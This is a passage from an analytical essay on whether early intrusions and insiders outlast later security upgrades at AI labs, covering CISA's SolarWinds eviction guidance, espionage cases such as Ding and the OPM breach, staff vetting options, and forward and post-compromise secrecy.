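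To prepare, the agency first works out which systems accept the same identities, because an intruder with one set of credentials could have reached all of them. It then traces the activity of every account that the Orion server used or stored. If it cannot confirm that all this activity was innocent, it must assume that the intruder holds the most powerful credentials on that server. It also searches for forged tokens and known implants, audits its network devices and cloud accounts, and closes unnecessary connections. Staff must discuss the plan only through channels outside the suspect network.

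**Eviction.** CISA told agencies to complete these steps in full and in order:

1. Disconnect the network from the internet.
2. Reset the account that Windows uses to issue login tickets inside the network, and then reset it again. Windows remembers this account's previous password, so tickets forged with the old one can survive a single reset.
3. Delete the implants found during preparation, which staff can do while they wait for the resets to finish.
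4. Check the software on network devices against the manufacturer's copy, reload it if possible and restart them.
5. Cancel any second-factor device that nobody can account for.
6. Erase and rebuild the computers that the intruder altered.
7. Regain control of the identity system, with separate accounts for different administrative tasks, a second factor for all of them, and dedicated computers for administrators.
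8. Replace every secret. This covers the passwords of all users, administrators and service accounts, the keys on network devices, and the secrets behind the second-factor system.
9. Cut the link between the office network and Microsoft's cloud, repair the cloud accounts and then cancel all existing tokens.
10. Restart all servers and workstations.
11. Verify that each step is complete, and keep any unfinished machine off the network.

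The order of these steps matters because, as in Operation Highland, implants could record any new passwords that employees chose before the rebuilding. Similarly, if administrators cancelled the cloud tokens before repairing the privileged accounts, an intruder who controlled one of those accounts could obtain new tokens.

CISA expected the network to be offline for three to five days. An agency could disconnect fewer machines if it could identify everything compromised, but CISA cautioned that an intruder who has stolen many credentials often looks like an ordinary user. Every computer had to be switched on to receive the changes, and in 2021 many were laptops in employees' homes. CISA suggested confining computers that connected late to a small, separate network until staff had checked them.

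The guidance allowed agencies to leave a computer as it was, without erasing it, if the intruder had read data on it but apparently altered nothing. This saves a great deal of work but risks missing an alteration that left no obvious sign.

Afterwards, the agency's leaders receive an assessment of the remaining risk and decide whether to reconnect. Administrators then have 60 days to finish the new controls on their own accounts, which CISA expected to disrupt normal work. Monitoring for the intruder's return starts at once and has no fixed end. CISA asked for extended vigilance because these attackers had shown "extreme patience".

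### Why a partial removal can alert the intruder

Closing one foothold immediately can alert the intruder, who may then use a spare, create another or delete logs. Volexity saw attackers keep a spare foothold at the think tank. They mostly worked with ordinary administrative tools and largely kept their malware for specific tasks, as a fallback when they lost other access. Deleting only the malware would have removed the backup and left their main route open.

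The intruder may also learn of the plan before the defenders begin. CISA found that attackers were targeting the email of IT staff and incident responders. Its alert therefore recommends a separate communication channel, a call list for important decisions, and a description of the "normal business" that staff should continue on the suspect network so that nothing seems to have changed.

The intruder can go on stealing while the defenders prepare, so waiting is easier to justify when the intruder is reading email that has already been leaking for months than when one more day might be enough to copy a model's weights. A lab whose weights are at risk could disconnect the servers that hold them and accept that this might alert the intruder.

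On 13 December 2020, CISA directed agencies to disconnect affected copies of Orion immediately and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. CISA could not have kept this secret, because the attack was already public and thousands of customers had to be told about it. It published the full eviction procedure five months later, so any intruders still in agency networks by then had long known that the government was looking for them.

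### Whether the eviction worked

Nobody outside the SVR knows for certain whether its intruders still had access. Goldstein, CISA's head of cybersecurity, wrote cautiously in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats* that the guidance would help organisations "reduce the likelihood" that an intruder kept a foothold.

In June 2021 CISA was still helping several agencies carry out the removal. GAO reported in January 2022 that the SolarWinds response was continuing, but that agencies had finished responding to a different campaign, in which Chinese hackers exploited Microsoft's Exchange email servers. The Exchange campaign had become public almost three months after the SolarWinds one. Its clean-up may have been quicker partly because the attackers had installed web shells, small remote-access programs that remain after a patch but are files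 that defenders can find and delete.

The House Oversight Committee's statement quotes GAO's finding that the work had given "a degree of confidence that the threat actor is no longer present", but that the SVR might still have undiscovered access to agencies and companies. Six agencies told the auditors that they couldn't collect enough data to determine what had happened on their networks. Some kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none.

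Even a 180-day log would have been too short. On the day the attack became public, it would have reached back only to mid-June 2020, but CISA dates the compromises to March or earlier. An agency with such a log would have had no record of the first three months, when an intruder would probably have set up the most important footholds. Finding no sign of intrusion in the log would be some reassurance, but not about those months.

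CISA closed the directive in January 2026, and HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* reports that CISA judged the objectives to have been achieved. By then agencies had probably replaced many of the machines and keys involved. But the closure was an administrative decision about whether the orders were still useful, and CISA did not accompany it with new evidence that the intruders had gone.

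### Survival and re-entry

An intruder who reappears after a clean-up may have kept access throughout or may have broken in again. Continued access means the eviction failed, while a second break-in means the hardening was inadequate, even if the eviction fully succeeded. Only continued access directly supports the claim that an early intrusion outlasts later security, but accounts of returning hackers often treat the two as the same.

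Volexity responded to three intrusions by the same attackers at one think tank. In the first, it found and removed several implants that had let the attackers stay undetected for years. The attackers came back through a flaw in the organisation's email server, and then again in June and July 2020 through SolarWinds' Orion software. Both returns used a new way in, so they are evidence of re-entry by an intruder who badly wanted the email of a few executives and policy experts.

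In the second incident, the attackers also stole a key, this time a secret that the mail server shared with Duo, the company that provided the second-factor check. They copied it from the server and used it to forge the marker that a browser receives after passing the check. They still needed a username and password, but the server then admitted them without contacting Duo. Reuters' *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months* (2020) gives the account of Steven Adair, Volexity's president, whose team was in the final stages of removing the hackers when it saw them enter the email system despite recently changed passwords.

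Changing passwords did not affect the Duo secret, which would have kept working until somebody replaced it. The case therefore shows that a stolen secret can outlast an ordinary clean-up. Volexity did not say when the attackers copied the secret, so it is unclear whether they took it during the first intrusion or after returning through the email server.

A more recent case has the same ambiguity. CyberSensus' *A Breach That Kept Restarting* summarises Volexity's work on a Chinese group that spent at least 18 months in a victim's network before anyone noticed, and also compromised the company that managed the victim's IT. After the clean-up, the group used stolen credentials to set up remote access on the victim's firewall. If the group stole those credentials during the first intrusion, the clean-up had left it a way back in, even if no implant remained.

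The SVR returned to Microsoft after the SolarWinds campaign, during which, TechTarget reported, someone used an internal Microsoft account to view source code. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the SVR had been reading some of its corporate email since late November 2023. The hackers had tried common passwords on many accounts until one worked. That account was on an old test system that did not require a second factor. A forgotten test application there still had powerful permissions in Microsoft's main corporate environment. The hackers used it to create more applications and gave these access to mailboxes, including those of senior executives and security and legal staff. They were looking for, among other things, what Microsoft knew about them.

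Microsoft described this as a new break-in, and no public evidence connects it to a foothold from 2020. It therefore counts as re-entry, three years after an attack that gave Microsoft good reason to tighten its security. The hardening had not covered the old test system, and requiring a second factor there would probably have blocked that route.

The hackers' later use of stolen secrets is closer to survival. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, but in March it reported that the hackers were using secrets found in the stolen emails to gain or attempt further access, and had reached some source code and internal systems. Customers had sent some of those secrets to Microsoft by email, and a customer's password could still work after Microsoft removed the hackers from its mailboxes. In April CISA ordered federal agencies to search their stolen correspondence with Microsoft for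 credentials and replace any they found.

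## Staff hired before vetting began

An organisation can replace every password and machine and still employ someone who works for an outsider. That person needs no implant or stolen key, because the organisation will issue them a new laptop and password. CISA's eleven steps for evicting intruders after SolarWinds would have left such an employee's access intact.

Vetting means checking people's identity, history and outside ties before trusting them with access. An employer that introduces it late will find it easiest to start with applicants, because it can make the check a condition of the job offer and turn away anyone who refuses or fails. Existing employees are harder to vet because they have contracts and half-finished projects, and the employer must decide what to do with those who refuse or fail. The simplest course is to let existing employees keep their access unchecked, which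 lawyers call grandfathering. The alternative, retrospective vetting, is to run background checks on them too.

Staff turnover solves part of the problem. Suppose a lab has 1,000 unvetted employees when it starts checking applicants, 15% of them leave each year, and the lab grows to 4,000 people in three years. About 614 of the original employees remain, or 15% of the workforce. But they probably hold much more than 15% of the access. Some of them built the systems and still have administrator rights from when the company was too small to separate duties. Others have changed teams several times and kept their old permissions, or now run the teams.

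None of this makes long-serving staff more likely to be spies. Their colleagues have watched them work for years, and many own shares worth more than a foreign government would offer. But a disloyal long-serving employee could do more damage than a disloyal new recruit.

### Placed, recruited or coerced

Nevo lists candidate placement, bribery and extortion as separate ways of attacking a lab through its people. A background check works differently against each, because it examines a person's past and some of these attacks begin after hiring.

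| How the person becomes a foothold | What a check at hiring can find |
|---|---|
| An outsider places an agent who uses a false identity | Forged documents or an invented career, but often not a stolen identity with a genuine history |
| An outsider places an agent who uses their own name | Indirect signs, such as unexplained money or undeclared contacts |
| An outsider recruits an employee later | Nothing, because nothing has happened yet |
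| An outsider threatens or pressures an employee | Debts or relatives abroad, but not whether anyone will exploit them |

In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains office workers to recognise online fraud, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews, and a background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real person. The company caught him when his new laptop began loading malware. An agent who uses their own name can go undetected for much longer. Ana Montes had agreed to help Cuban intelligence before she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she worked there for 16 years until her arrest.

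Saudi Arabia recruited Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, after Twitter had hired him, so a check when he joined could not have found the relationship. Scripps News, citing court documents, reported that he began working for Saudi Arabia in 2014, a week after meeting a foreign official in London, and that he received $100,000 in wire transfers. A jury later found him guilty on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*.

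Coercion is harder still to predict. A check can show that an engineer has parents in an authoritarian country, but thousands of loyal engineers do too, and the authorities there may wait years before putting pressure on the parents. The engineer may also be the first to know about the coercion. Nevo therefore wants clear procedures for threatened staff to report to the government, which would give them somewhere to turn for help.

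### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the chips, network hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

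Tucker (2024), in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, recounts the indictment's version of events. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023, and three days later Google learned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

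Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The theft convictions stood, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria describing the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's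 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, which covered the State Department's sanctions on his business network.

The court found too little evidence that Ding was a Chinese spy inside an AI company, though people sometimes cite him as one. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that his lawyer told the jury he "never used" the files and never transferred them or tried to sell them. The case does show that a trusted employee could take a large quantity of valuable material from a company that had been strengthening its network for more than a decade.

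A background check when Google hired him in 2019 would probably not have helped, since the thefts began three years later. The useful warning signs appeared while he worked there: undeclared jobs, large uploads to a personal account, and his badge being used in California while he was in China. Google could have looked for all of these without having judged his loyalty at hiring.

### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

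On or around 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) describes a thumb-sized circuit board, sold for $13.99, that somebody had wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, of hiding the device and returning on 5 October to look behind the television. Security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room that day and found a second recorder.

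OpenAI informed the FBI and gradually disabled his access while the investigation continued, perhaps to avoid alerting him. CISA advises the same caution when evicting network intruders. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Wall Street Journal's coverage. Neither the charge nor the evidence so far establishes that he was working for a government. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the court in October that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative. The prosecutors left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government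 or both, and wrote that more serious charges might follow.

Prosecutors also cited travel by Alfozan's wife and child. They said that the Saudi government had first paid for one-way tickets and that a member of the Saudi military had booked a replacement flight. Alfozan's lawyers replied that this man was a relative by marriage and that his wife had left because of a visa problem. On 24 November the judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

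OpenAI reported no sign that anyone had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data. That does not rule out a leak of unpublished research, which executives discussed in the room. OpenAI's security team could not read the recorder's memory card because it was encrypted.

The case only loosely fits the argument about early staff. OpenAI was already a large company when Alfozan joined, and the reported allegations do not cover what checks it ran on him. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) mentions that his LinkedIn profile lists an earlier job at Meta, so a check of his employment history would presumably have confirmed that he had worked at another leading technology company. If the allegations are true, he could have formed the plan before he joined OpenAI or at any time in the following 14 months.

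### What the labs have done

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 2026. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles and "tented spaces". In August 2025, a month after Alfozan joined, it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

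Anthropic also discussed the threat in its filing with the US securities regulator before listing its shares in November. "We have been and expect that we will continue to be targeted" by applicants using false identities, the company wrote. It added that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies list many remote dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic wrote that applicants using false identities had already targeted it. The statement does not reveal how many of these applicants got jobs or who sent them.

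Of these measures, monitoring and restricted buildings affect people who already work at the labs. "Strict vetting" may not, because a lab could truthfully use the phrase while checking only new recruits. The important details are whether the lab has gone back to vet the people it hired as a start-up, and what it did about those who declined.

### Fuchs, Hall and the Atomic Energy Act

The Manhattan Project also recruited scientists in a hurry and tightened its checks later. It vetted people from the start, but General Leslie Groves, who ran it, could overrule his security officers. In July 1943 he ordered them to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, despite Oppenheimer's communist associations, because Groves considered him essential.

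Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He joined Britain's bomb project in 1941 and offered his help to Soviet intelligence the same year. MI5, the British security service, had a report of his communism, but it came from the Nazi authorities and officials gave it little weight. The Americans relied on British assurances when he went to the United States with a team of British scientists. While working at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

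Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944. That October, on leave in New York, he sought out Soviet contacts and volunteered information about the same bomb. Investigators could have found relevant facts about Fuchs before he started, but Hall had almost no adult history to examine and made his offer only after several months at the laboratory.

Congress tightened the rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which transferred the programme to a civilian commission. From then on, the FBI had to investigate a person's character, associations and loyalty before the commission could allow access to restricted data. People whom the Manhattan Project had already allowed to see such data needed the same check, but they could keep their access while the FBI investigated them and the commission made its decision. The Act set no deadline for checking them.

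By the time the commission took over in January 1947, Fuchs and Hall had both left Los Alamos. Fuchs was now at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre, where MI5 reviewed his case and opened his mail for a while but found nothing. He went on passing secrets. American codebreakers finally exposed both men through their work on wartime Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and received a 14-year sentence. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government never charged him.

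The Act is a sensible precedent for labs, because it kept the work going without exempting anyone permanently. But Fuchs's case is a reason to expect less from the check itself. MI5 missed him even though it had a clue to his politics, reviewed him while he was spying, and had the power to intercept mail, which no AI company has. Both men had already handed over the bomb's design before the new rules existed, so a stricter check in 1947 could only have limited later losses.

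### Spies who pass their checks

People who doubt that vetting works usually cite Aldrich Ames. He had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. An AI lab using a commercial background-check firm seems unlikely to be better than the CIA at finding spies on its own staff.

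Ames passed his original vetting before he had betrayed anyone, so his case is little evidence about checks on applicants. Later checks also failed to catch him, even though in 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a government salary of less than $70,000 a year. Colleagues noticed his spending, but the examiner who tested him in 1991 did not have the full financial picture. Investigators made progress when they compared his bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. This suggests that repeated checks can work if someone combines the different kinds of evidence.

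The reply has a limit, though, because the CIA took nine years to do that, and at least ten of its Soviet sources had died by then. Famous failures also don't show how often vetting fails overall, because nobody counts the agents it deterred from applying, and those who passed and were never discovered can't be counted. A lab should treat a clean result as modest evidence of loyalty and plan for the possibility that it is wrong.

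### Four ways to treat existing staff

| Option | Main cost | Main legal difficulty in the US | Likely loss of talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-vet everyone | Months of investigation, and many false alarms | Treating people differently by origin; getting consent | Highest |
| Re-vet by role | Deciding which roles matter | The same, for fewer people | Moderate, but among the hardest people to replace |
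| Check continuously | A permanent monitoring team, and less privacy | Privacy and employment law | Depends on how intrusive it is |
| Reduce access without judging people | Slower research | Few, if the rule follows the job | Some researchers may leave for more open labs |

Cost is unlikely to determine whether a lab vets its existing staff. If a thorough investigation cost $6,000, checking 5,000 people would cost $30 million, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing. False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of those 5,000 people are agents, and that the check flags 40% of agents and 2% of loyal staff. On average, it would flag two agents and about 100 loyal people.

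If the lab checked only the 300 people who can reach the weights or the most important research, and three of the agents were among them, the check would flag about one agent and six loyal people. It would find fewer agents, but with five false alarms for each one instead of 50. The lower ratio depends entirely on agents being concentrated in sensitive jobs. If they were spread evenly through the company, the ratio would be 50 to one in either case.

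The law limits how a lab can act on suspicions about its staff. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. US immigration law also forbids most employers, when hiring or firing, to favour citizens over certain other groups, including refugees and many permanent residents. Exceptions exist for jobs that require a government clearance and for citizenship rules imposed by a law or government contract, but neither would normally apply to a lab acting on its own initiative. Such a lab can ask everyone in a role about foreign contacts and outside income, but it can't re-vet only the employees born in China. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, equality law also forbids discrimination by nationality.

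Federal law also requires employers to get an employee's written permission before buying a background report, and bars most private employers from using lie detectors for routine screening. Nevo accepts that proper screening may need exemptions from employment law, and cites the US nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent. He wants two federal agencies, CISA and the one that handles security clearances, to develop the process. Government involvement might also help because intelligence agencies may hold information about a foreign recruiter that no commercial investigator could find.

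A lab could lose good people even if it stayed within the law. Many leading AI researchers in the US were born abroad, and a check that is neutral on paper would be slower and more intrusive for them. An extreme historical example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had worked on secret American projects during World War II. In 1950 the US government withdrew his clearance over alleged communist ties, then kept him in the country for five years before letting him go to China. This may have removed a risk, but it also gave a rival one of the best engineers in the field, who went on to lead China's missile development.

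Continuous checks are the only form of vetting that could have caught Ding or Abouammo, because both changed after they were hired. A lab could run such checks without reading private messages, by requiring staff to declare outside jobs, comparing badge records with travel, and investigating unusual downloads. But the people who do this work learn a lot about their colleagues, which makes them attractive targets for recruitment themselves.

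A lab can reduce access without having to decide who is loyal. If only 50 people need to handle the weights, the other 4,950 can lose that access on the same day without being accused of anything. This works equally well against an agent placed at hiring, an employee recruited later and a victim of blackmail, and it gives outsiders less reason to threaten employees. A lab could reasonably do this first, then re-vet the people who still need access and check them continuously. Fewer people would then face intrusive checks, but the lab would still rely on those imperfect checks for the few people who could do the most harm. Employees also keep what they already know, so a researcher who loses access to a training method's code can still explain the method to someone else.

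## Secrets stolen before the upgrade

The argument's fourth premise, that some losses cannot be reversed however much a lab later improves its security, is true of some secrets. But a lab can cancel others, and many of the most valuable secrets become outdated on their own.

A revocable secret, such as a password, is one that its owner can make useless to a thief by replacing it. A decaying secret, such as a product roadmap, can't be replaced but loses value with time. A lasting secret can't be replaced and keeps its value. Fingerprints are an example, because they identify a person for life.

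| What a lab could lose | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, session tokens, signing keys | Revocable | The lab can issue new ones and reject the old |
| Decryption keys | Revocable for new data only | A new key doesn't protect encrypted files that the thief already has |
| Roadmaps and launch plans | Decaying | Events overtake them |
| Algorithmic secrets | Decaying | Rivals rediscover the method or find a better one |
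| Model weights | Decaying, with exceptions | Better models become available to everyone |
| Staff files and users' conversations | Lasting | They describe real people, who can't change their past |
| Dangerous technical findings | Mostly lasting | The facts behind them stay true |

Some of these placements are debatable. Stolen weights may not be a lasting loss, because most thieves want an advantage over people who don't have the model, and that advantage disappears once equally good models are easy to get. But the copy will run just as well in ten years, so a model that can do something dangerous, such as help design a biological weapon, will still be dangerous after better models appear.

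A training method can also stay in use for years. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, dates from 2017, but it gives nobody an advantage because Google published it. An algorithmic secret is valuable only while rivals lack it, and they can learn it by experimenting or by hiring someone who knows it.

Dangerous findings differ in how easily they can be countered after they are stolen. If a lab's model discovers a flaw in a program, the vendor can patch the flaw, and the stolen finding becomes useless against everyone who installs the patch. A method for making a biological virus more contagious can't be patched. Weaknesses in cryptography fall between these, because people can stop using the affected method but can't repair the mathematics.

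Stolen secrets become less valuable to the thief as they age, but that doesn't undo any harm to the owner. The business plans that intruders took from Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company, can't have been worth much after it went bankrupt in 2009, but any harm to Nortel had been done by then.

### The theft from the Office of Personnel Management

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages the federal civilian workforce, and in 2015 it also ran most background investigations for security clearances. That year it disclosed that intruders had taken three sets of records:

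- personnel files on 4.2 million current and former federal employees
- background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, of whom 1.8 million had never applied for a clearance and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners
- the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, after a first estimate of 1.1 million

The groups overlapped, so the total was about 22 million people. The clearance form ran to more than 100 pages and asked about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health. A foreign intelligence service could search the answers for officials who might be open to bribery or blackmail. It could also suspect that a supposed diplomat with no file among the State Department's records was a spy, so the CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution. US officials blamed Chinese hackers, and China denied that its government was responsible.

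In March 2014 OPM learned that an intruder was in its network. Its staff watched the intruder for two months, then removed them on 27 May in an operation they called the "Big Bang". A House committee that investigated the theft found that the operation had missed a second intruder, who had logged in on 7 May with a contractor's credentials. After the apparently successful clean-up, the second intruder took the background investigations that summer, the personnel files in December and the fingerprints the following March. OPM did not discover the intrusion until April 2015.

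OPM could cancel the contractor's credentials, but it could do very little about the stolen records. Congress required the government to offer the victims at least ten years of identity-theft protection, which helps against fraud but not against recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. By 2026, some of the victims had retired and many of the debts and addresses were out of date, but the fingerprints, family ties and medical histories mostly hadn't changed.

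An AI lab holds similar files on a smaller scale. If it re-vets its existing staff, it will create a list of engineers who have debts or vulnerable relatives abroad, which an intelligence recruiter would want. Users' conversations with a chatbot can be as revealing as a clearance form, and there are far more of them. A lab can reduce this risk by deleting records it no longer needs, but this doesn't help with records that have already been stolen.

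### Recording now and decrypting later

Some thieves take data that they can't yet read. A spy who taps a cable between two data centres may collect only encrypted traffic, but can store it cheaply in case a future computer or mathematical discovery breaks the encryption. On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) warned: "Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available." It told the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

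Recent discoveries at AI companies had added to the NSA's concern. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain encryption methods used online. The flaws are mathematical, but they do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

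Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the encryption protecting bank accounts and state secrets does not yet appear to have been cracked. The NSA did not identify the algorithms at risk, so outsiders can't tell which recordings could eventually be read, or how soon.

Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The upgrade will protect what they send afterwards, but not traffic that somebody has already recorded, possibly without ever entering the lab's network.

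The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years until the owner has replaced the encryption, and z the number of years until an attacker can break it. If x + y > z, the attacker can read some of the data while it still matters. Suppose y is half a year and z is five years, which is an invented figure. Weights that must stay secret for two years are safe, because 2 + 0.5 is less than 5, but a staff file that must stay secret for 40 years is not. A lab might therefore start by replacing the encryption on systems that carry personal records, even though the weights are worth more today.

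### Forward secrecy

Two properties of encrypted communication limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. Forward secrecy protects messages sent before the theft, and post-compromise security protects messages sent after it.

Without forward secrecy, someone who steals a long-term key can decrypt conversations recorded before the theft. Suppose Alice's computer chooses a temporary key for a conversation and sends it to Bob's computer, encrypted with Bob's long-term public key. An eavesdropper records the whole exchange. Three years later, the eavesdropper steals Bob's long-term private key, decrypts the temporary key and reads the conversation. Replacing Bob's key at that point would not protect what was already recorded.

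The usual solution is a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange:

1. Alice picks a random number x and sends Bob gˣ, where g is a public number and the arithmetic is of a kind that is hard to reverse. She signs the message with her long-term key.
2. Bob picks a random number y and sends back gʸ, signed with his own long-term key.
3. Alice raises gʸ to the power x and Bob raises gˣ to the power y. Both get gˣʸ, from which they derive the key for this session.
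4. When the session ends, both delete x, y and the session key.

The long-term keys are now used only to prove identity. *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (Garratt, 2018) defines forward secrecy as the property that, once a session is complete, the long-term keys of everyone in it are not enough to recover the session key. An eavesdropper who steals both long-term keys next year can impersonate Alice or Bob but can't find the gˣʸ of last year's conversation.

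Forward secrecy does not protect recorded traffic if the attacker later breaks the mathematics. The recording contains gˣ and gʸ, and anyone who learns to calculate x from gˣ can then calculate the session key. Forward secrecy also does not protect saved messages, so an intruder who gets into Bob's laptop can read any conversations he keeps there.

### Post-compromise security

Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt first formally defined post-compromise security in 2016. In Garratt's informal definition, a protocol has this property if Alice still has some guarantee about her communication with Bob after an attacker has compromised Bob's secrets. Garratt showed that protocols can achieve this in two situations, even though an attacker with Bob's keys might seem able to do everything Bob does.

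In the milder case, which he calls weak compromise, the attacker can use Bob's long-term key for a while but can't copy it, perhaps because it is inside a hardware security module. The attacker can still collect signatures to use after losing access. In the exchange above, the attacker could choose a number z, have the module sign gᶻ in Bob's name, and use the signed message months later to impersonate him. To prevent this, Alice sends a fresh random number at the start of each session, and Bob's signature must cover it. The attacker can't collect that signature in advance because the number doesn't exist yet. Garratt found that one proposal for TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, lacked this protection because the server signed some temporary keys in advance. A hardware module therefore limits what an intruder can do after leaving only if signatures made during the intrusion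 are useless later.

In the more serious case, the attacker has copied the long-term key. Alice and Bob can then recover only if their software carries something over from one session to the next. Call the shared secret at the end of session n sₙ. In each new session, both sides calculate the next secret from the previous one and a fresh Diffie–Hellman result:

sₙ = F(sₙ₋₁, gˣʸ)

They derive the session key from the same inputs. F is a public function whose output reveals nothing useful about its inputs. Suppose an attacker learns both long-term keys and s₄. If the attacker only listens to session 5, the fresh gˣʸ stays hidden, so the attacker can't calculate s₅ or impersonate Bob in session 6. But an attacker who impersonates Bob during session 5 helps create s₅ and can keep impersonating him. Recovery requires at least one session that the attacker did not compromise.

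| Situation | Forward secrecy | Post-compromise security |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker recorded messages, then stole the long-term keys | Protects the recorded messages | Does not help |
| The attacker stole the keys and wants to impersonate Bob later | Does not help | Helps after one uncompromised session |
| The attacker still has an implant on Bob's device | Does not protect new messages | Does not protect new messages |
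| The attacker recorded all the traffic and later breaks the mathematics | Does not help | Does not help |
| The attacker copied stored files | Does not help | Does not help |

Even the protection in the second row is hard to get in practice. Cremers, Medinger and Naska (2024) proved in *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems* that no messaging app can give its users full post-compromise security if it lets them continue a conversation after a hardware fault or after restoring an old backup. Such an app has to let a user start a new session without the latest shared secret, so an attacker who has stolen the user's identity key can start one too, even if all the existing sessions have recovered. Better session management would bring these apps closer to full post-compromise security.

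Lab staff may use a messaging app to plan how to evict an intruder. If the intruder once copied the identity key from an engineer's phone, the app may not become secure again by itself, however many messages the engineer sends. It would be safer to give the engineer a clean phone with a new identity key and have colleagues check the key in person.

### How fast stolen models and methods lose value

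Encryption cannot protect weights that a thief has already copied. Their value falls over time, though, and the price of AI gives some idea of how quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost had fallen about 13-fold a year, with the rate slowing from 75-fold a year when a score is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

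In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for an average of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. If a thief had stolen the older model's weights and could run them for a tenth of OpenAI's price, or 3 cents a question, they would still pay 75 times as much as a customer of the newer model, so the stolen copy would not be worth running for ordinary work.

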